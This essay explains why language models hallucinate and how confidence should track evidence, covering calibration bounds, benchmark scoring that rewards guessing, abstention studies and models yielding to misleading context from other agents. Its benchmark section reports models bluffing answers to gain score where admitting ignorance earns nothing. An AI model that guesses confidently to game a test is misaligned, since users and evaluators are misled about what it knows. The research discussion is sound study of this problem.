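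*Truth in Contrast* (2026) describes a method that compares the probabilities a model assigns to the same claim under factual and non-factual conditions. Errors that affect both probabilities equally cancel out, and the method substantially improved calibration. In languages with fewer resources, however, this method and competing methods were all poor at telling true claims from false ones. The model also learned from text what counts as factual, so a falsehood that most people present as fact would presumably still score well.

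### Errors from an error-free corpus

Even if every statement in a corpus were true, a model that matched it would make some things up. Kalai and Vempala prove this for arbitrary facts, which a reader can't work out from any rule, such as who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday and where. They define calibration relative to text: if a model generates certain pieces of information with probability $z$, those pieces should have an average probability of $z$ in real text. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

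1. Count the facts that appear in exactly one of the $n$ training documents, and divide by $n$. Call the result $\widehat{MF}$.
2. This number estimates the chance that the next real document will contain a fact that is missing from the training documents. If half of the posts so far contain a fact found nowhere else, about half of new posts will probably contain a new fact.
3. A calibrated model therefore gives about the same probability to statements it has never seen.
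4. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and nearly all of the possible ones are false.
5. So the share of its output that is false will be close to $\widehat{MF}$ or higher.

The facts that appear once are thus a way of estimating how many facts the corpus lacks, and the errors are mainly about the missing ones. The exact result is that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{error rate} \ge \widehat{MF} - \text{Mis} - \frac{3e^{-s}}{\delta} - \sqrt{\frac{6\ln(6/\delta)}{n}}.$$

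Here Mis measures how far the model is from calibration, and $e^{-s}$ is an upper limit on the ratio of true statements to false ones. Suppose 500,000 of a million posts contain a fact found nowhere else, possible falsehoods outnumber truths by 100,000 to 1, and Mis is 0.02. With $\delta = 0.01$, the bound is $0.5 - 0.02 - 0.003 - 0.006$, or about 0.47, so nearly half of the model's statements of this kind would be false.

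The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from an unchanging world, and that each contains at most one arbitrary fact. It also assumes that there are many more possible falsehoods than truths, and that after training all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. The last assumption fails for someone who eats the same lunch every day, because a model could predict tomorrow's lunch. The result gives no reason to expect errors about arithmetic or about facts that many documents state, such as the melting point of salt.

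A model can make these errors even when its probabilities are right. A model with no information about someone's birthday should give each date a probability of about 1 in 365, which is calibrated to the world as well as to text. The error comes when it picks one date and states it as fact. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

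"Why Language Models Hallucinate" (2025) extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, Kalai and his coauthors expect a model that has had only pretraining to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. They don't think such errors are inevitable after further training. A system could avoid them by answering a fixed list of questions from a database and declining all others, but its output would no longer match the distribution of the training text.

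### Why tests reward guessing

Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed mark each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, guessing a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average and admitting ignorance earns nothing, so a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure.

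They propose that tests state a confidence threshold $t$ and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is above zero only if $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of factual recall launched in October 2026, effectively uses a penalty of 1. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score is 46, so about 22% of its answers must have been wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, 54. When it doesn't answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer only 11% of the time and otherwise declines or answers partially. Together these figures imply that it gets about 59% right and 5% wrong. We can use them to work out what the two models would score with other penalties:

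| Penalty for a wrong answer | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68 | 59 |
| 1 | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | 2 | 45 |
| 9 | −130 | 18 |

Claude answers more questions correctly, but Gemini is much better at declining questions it would otherwise get wrong. The comparison is slightly unfair for the larger penalties, since both models might have declined more often if they had been told about them. Models have improved quickly on this kind of test. On the original questions, Artificial Analysis (2025) found that the best models scored only slightly above 0, and it has since recorded a score of 44 for GPT-6 Astra.

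A model that declines to answer more often isn't necessarily using its confidence to decide. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested four frontier models with stated confidence thresholds. Moon (2026) reports in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* that these models declined more often as the threshold rose, but that at thresholds of 75% and 90% they would all have scored better by never answering.

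Moon then tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. At a threshold of 75%, adding an instruction to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of questions the models declined from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the share by less than one percentage point. Even when Moon supplied the probability that an answer was correct, the threshold had hardly any effect on whether the models gave it.

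Training may calibrate a model's confidence better than instructions do. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that trains a model to answer factual questions when it knows the answer and to decline when it doesn't. Confident errors became less common during training, while accuracy on questions the model knew the answer to stayed about the same.

### Whether confidence follows evidence

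A justified believer should become more confident when good evidence arrives and less confident when it counts the other way. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, tested this by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o questions with passages of varying quality, and asking for an answer and a level of confidence. These are GPT-4o's averages on 200 science questions:

| Passage | Stated confidence | Accuracy |
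|---|---|---|
| None | 92.5% | 73.0% |
| Supports the right answer | 98.6% | 91.5% |
| Supports it, with some false sentences added | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| False | 87.5% | 67.5% |
| Irrelevant | 86.1% | 70.0% |

GPT-4o's confidence rose when a passage helped, but it was always 7 to 20 points too high. An irrelevant passage lowered its confidence by about 6 points, though it should have made no difference. GPT-3.5 did much worse on mathematical word problems, where false passages raised its confidence from 74% to 93% while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

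In a further test, every passage contained the right answer but the sources differed in credibility. Reputable sources raised the models' stated confidence without making their answers more accurate. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models don't have justified beliefs by the standards of Bayesian epistemology. That may be too strong, because the researchers recorded confidence in whatever answer the model gave. A model that reasonably trusted a false passage would become confident in a false answer, so high confidence after such a passage isn't always a failure to follow evidence. The two models tested also date from 2024.

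Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence by asking it the same question many times and measuring how often its answer stays the same. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly 30 times out of 30. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, accuracy fell to 33.8%.

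They suspected that the model knew some of these facts only in isolation. For each fact, they therefore asked about related facts too. If the question is who was the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union, for example, related questions might concern that person's career. Their measure combines the frequency of correct answers to the main question, $\hat{p}_0$, with the frequencies for $m$ related questions:

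$$S = \hat{p}_0 \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \hat{p}_i\right)^{1/m}$$

A model that always answers the main question correctly, but gets four related questions right 100%, 100%, 90% and 50% of the time, scores 0.82. Xu and colleagues built a set of 2,000 facts with about eight related facts each, and kept those that a model answered correctly every time on its own. They then compared the 35% of these facts with the highest scores with the 35% with the lowest. Under pressure from other agents, accuracy fell as follows:

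| Model | Fall for high-scoring facts | Fall for low-scoring facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 16.0% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3 30B | 17.6% | 28.8% |
| Qwen3 30B Thinking | 11.3% | 22.6% |
| OLMo 2 32B | 18.7% | 28.3% |

Knowing related facts evidently helped the models resist pressure, though it did not make them immune. Resisting isn't always right, since agreement among several agents can be good evidence if they are competent and haven't copied one another. Xu and colleagues also trained a model to keep its answers to newly learned facts when the context changed. Its average accuracy under pressure was 60.6%, compared with 33.4% for the better of two ordinary training methods. The researchers warn that the same training could help a model hold on to false information when someone corrects it.

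Dies and colleagues measure a related property, belief stability, which is how often support for a claim survives when the model considers it alongside its other beliefs. A claim's probability explained only 39% to 47% of the variation in stability, depending on the subject, so stability and confidence are not the same thing. The same claims also tended to be unusually stable or fragile for their probability across different models.

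The evidence that stability predicts behaviour is weaker. Less stable claims usually shifted more under challenge, but the 95% confidence interval excluded zero in that direction for only 11 of the 36 combinations of model and subject.

### How calibration relates to justification

Kim and colleagues describe matching confidence to actual frequencies as a norm of Bayesian epistemology. Theories of justification differ on whether a justified belief must meet this norm. Suppose a developer trains a model on forged but convincing medical studies. The model's confidence would be much too high across the whole subject, but an internalist might still call it reasonable because nothing available to the model reveals the forgery. A reliabilist would disagree, because a process isn't reliable enough to justify 90% confidence if only 60% of the claims it holds with that confidence are true.

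Even a reliabilist should look at long-run frequencies rather than a few results. A perfectly calibrated model that assigns 90% confidence to each of ten independent claims will get two or more of them wrong about a quarter of the time.

Calibration is not sufficient for justification on any of the main views. Suppose a model gives 80% to 200 claims, and 160 of them are true. It is calibrated on the whole set, but the results might divide like this:

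| Subject | Claims given 80% | True |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 100 | 98 |
| Wellness | 100 | 62 |

The model is underconfident about chemistry and overconfident about wellness, and the two errors happen to cancel. If it can tell the subjects apart, being right on average across both doesn't justify 80% confidence in a claim on a wellness blog.

A stricter test could require calibration within every group of claims that the model can distinguish, such as by subject or kind of source. This is a much better test, but it leads back to the generality problem, because if each group contained only one claim, calibration would require knowing whether each claim is true. Limiting the groups to differences that the model can detect avoids this, at least when many claims look alike to the model.

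A model can also become calibrated without gaining better reasons for its beliefs. Kalai and Vempala note that simple adjustments can calibrate any predictor after training. A developer who finds that a model's 90% answers are right 65% of the time could add a program that changes "90%" to "65%". Users could then rely on the number, but the model's beliefs would still depend on the same pages. Any beliefs produced by publicity campaigns would be no better founded than before.

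### Conflicting, single and forgotten sources

When sources conflict, a model should weigh them by their likelihood ratios and by how many separate origins they have. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 10%, and two independent sources disagree about it. One multiplies the odds by 4 and the other divides them by 4, so the probability is still 10%. The model would be wrong to answer 50% because the sources are evenly split. If asked whether antiperspirants are linked to breast cancer, the model should say that studies indicate a link is unlikely. It can add that many web pages claim otherwise, but it shouldn't describe a disagreement between studies and a rumour as an open scientific question.

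A claim with a single source can go wrong in two ways, because the source may be mistaken or the model may misremember it. Suppose local history sites are right about 90% of dates, and a model correctly recalls a date that it met once in training 70% of the time. If a misremembered date is never right by luck, the model should give the date it recalls a probability of

$$0.9 \times 0.7 = 0.63.$$

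On a test with a threshold of 75%, the model should decline to give the year the bridge opened, but it might still be confident enough to say the 1870s. Kalai and colleagues similarly suggest "Sometime in autumn" as a better answer than an exact date when a model is unsure of someone's birthday.

A model usually can't recall where it learned a claim, so its confidence should be the average reliability of the sources the claim might have come from, weighted by how likely each source is. If the source was equally likely to be an encyclopedia that is right 95% of the time or a forum that is right 60% of the time, the model's confidence should be about 78%. It shouldn't be higher merely because the claim seems familiar, since a rumour that appears on thousands of pages will seem familiar too.

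A model that can search should look for a source it can assess and base its answer on it. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) describes models trained to rely on supplied evidence instead of recall. Their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than ordinary models' confidence did. After further training to say "I don't know the answer", they scored 29.0 on a combined measure of reliability, compared with 23.2 for ordinary models with the same training. A model that can't search should say that it doesn't remember the source, because inventing a plausible citation would give the user a reason for confidence that the model doesn't have.
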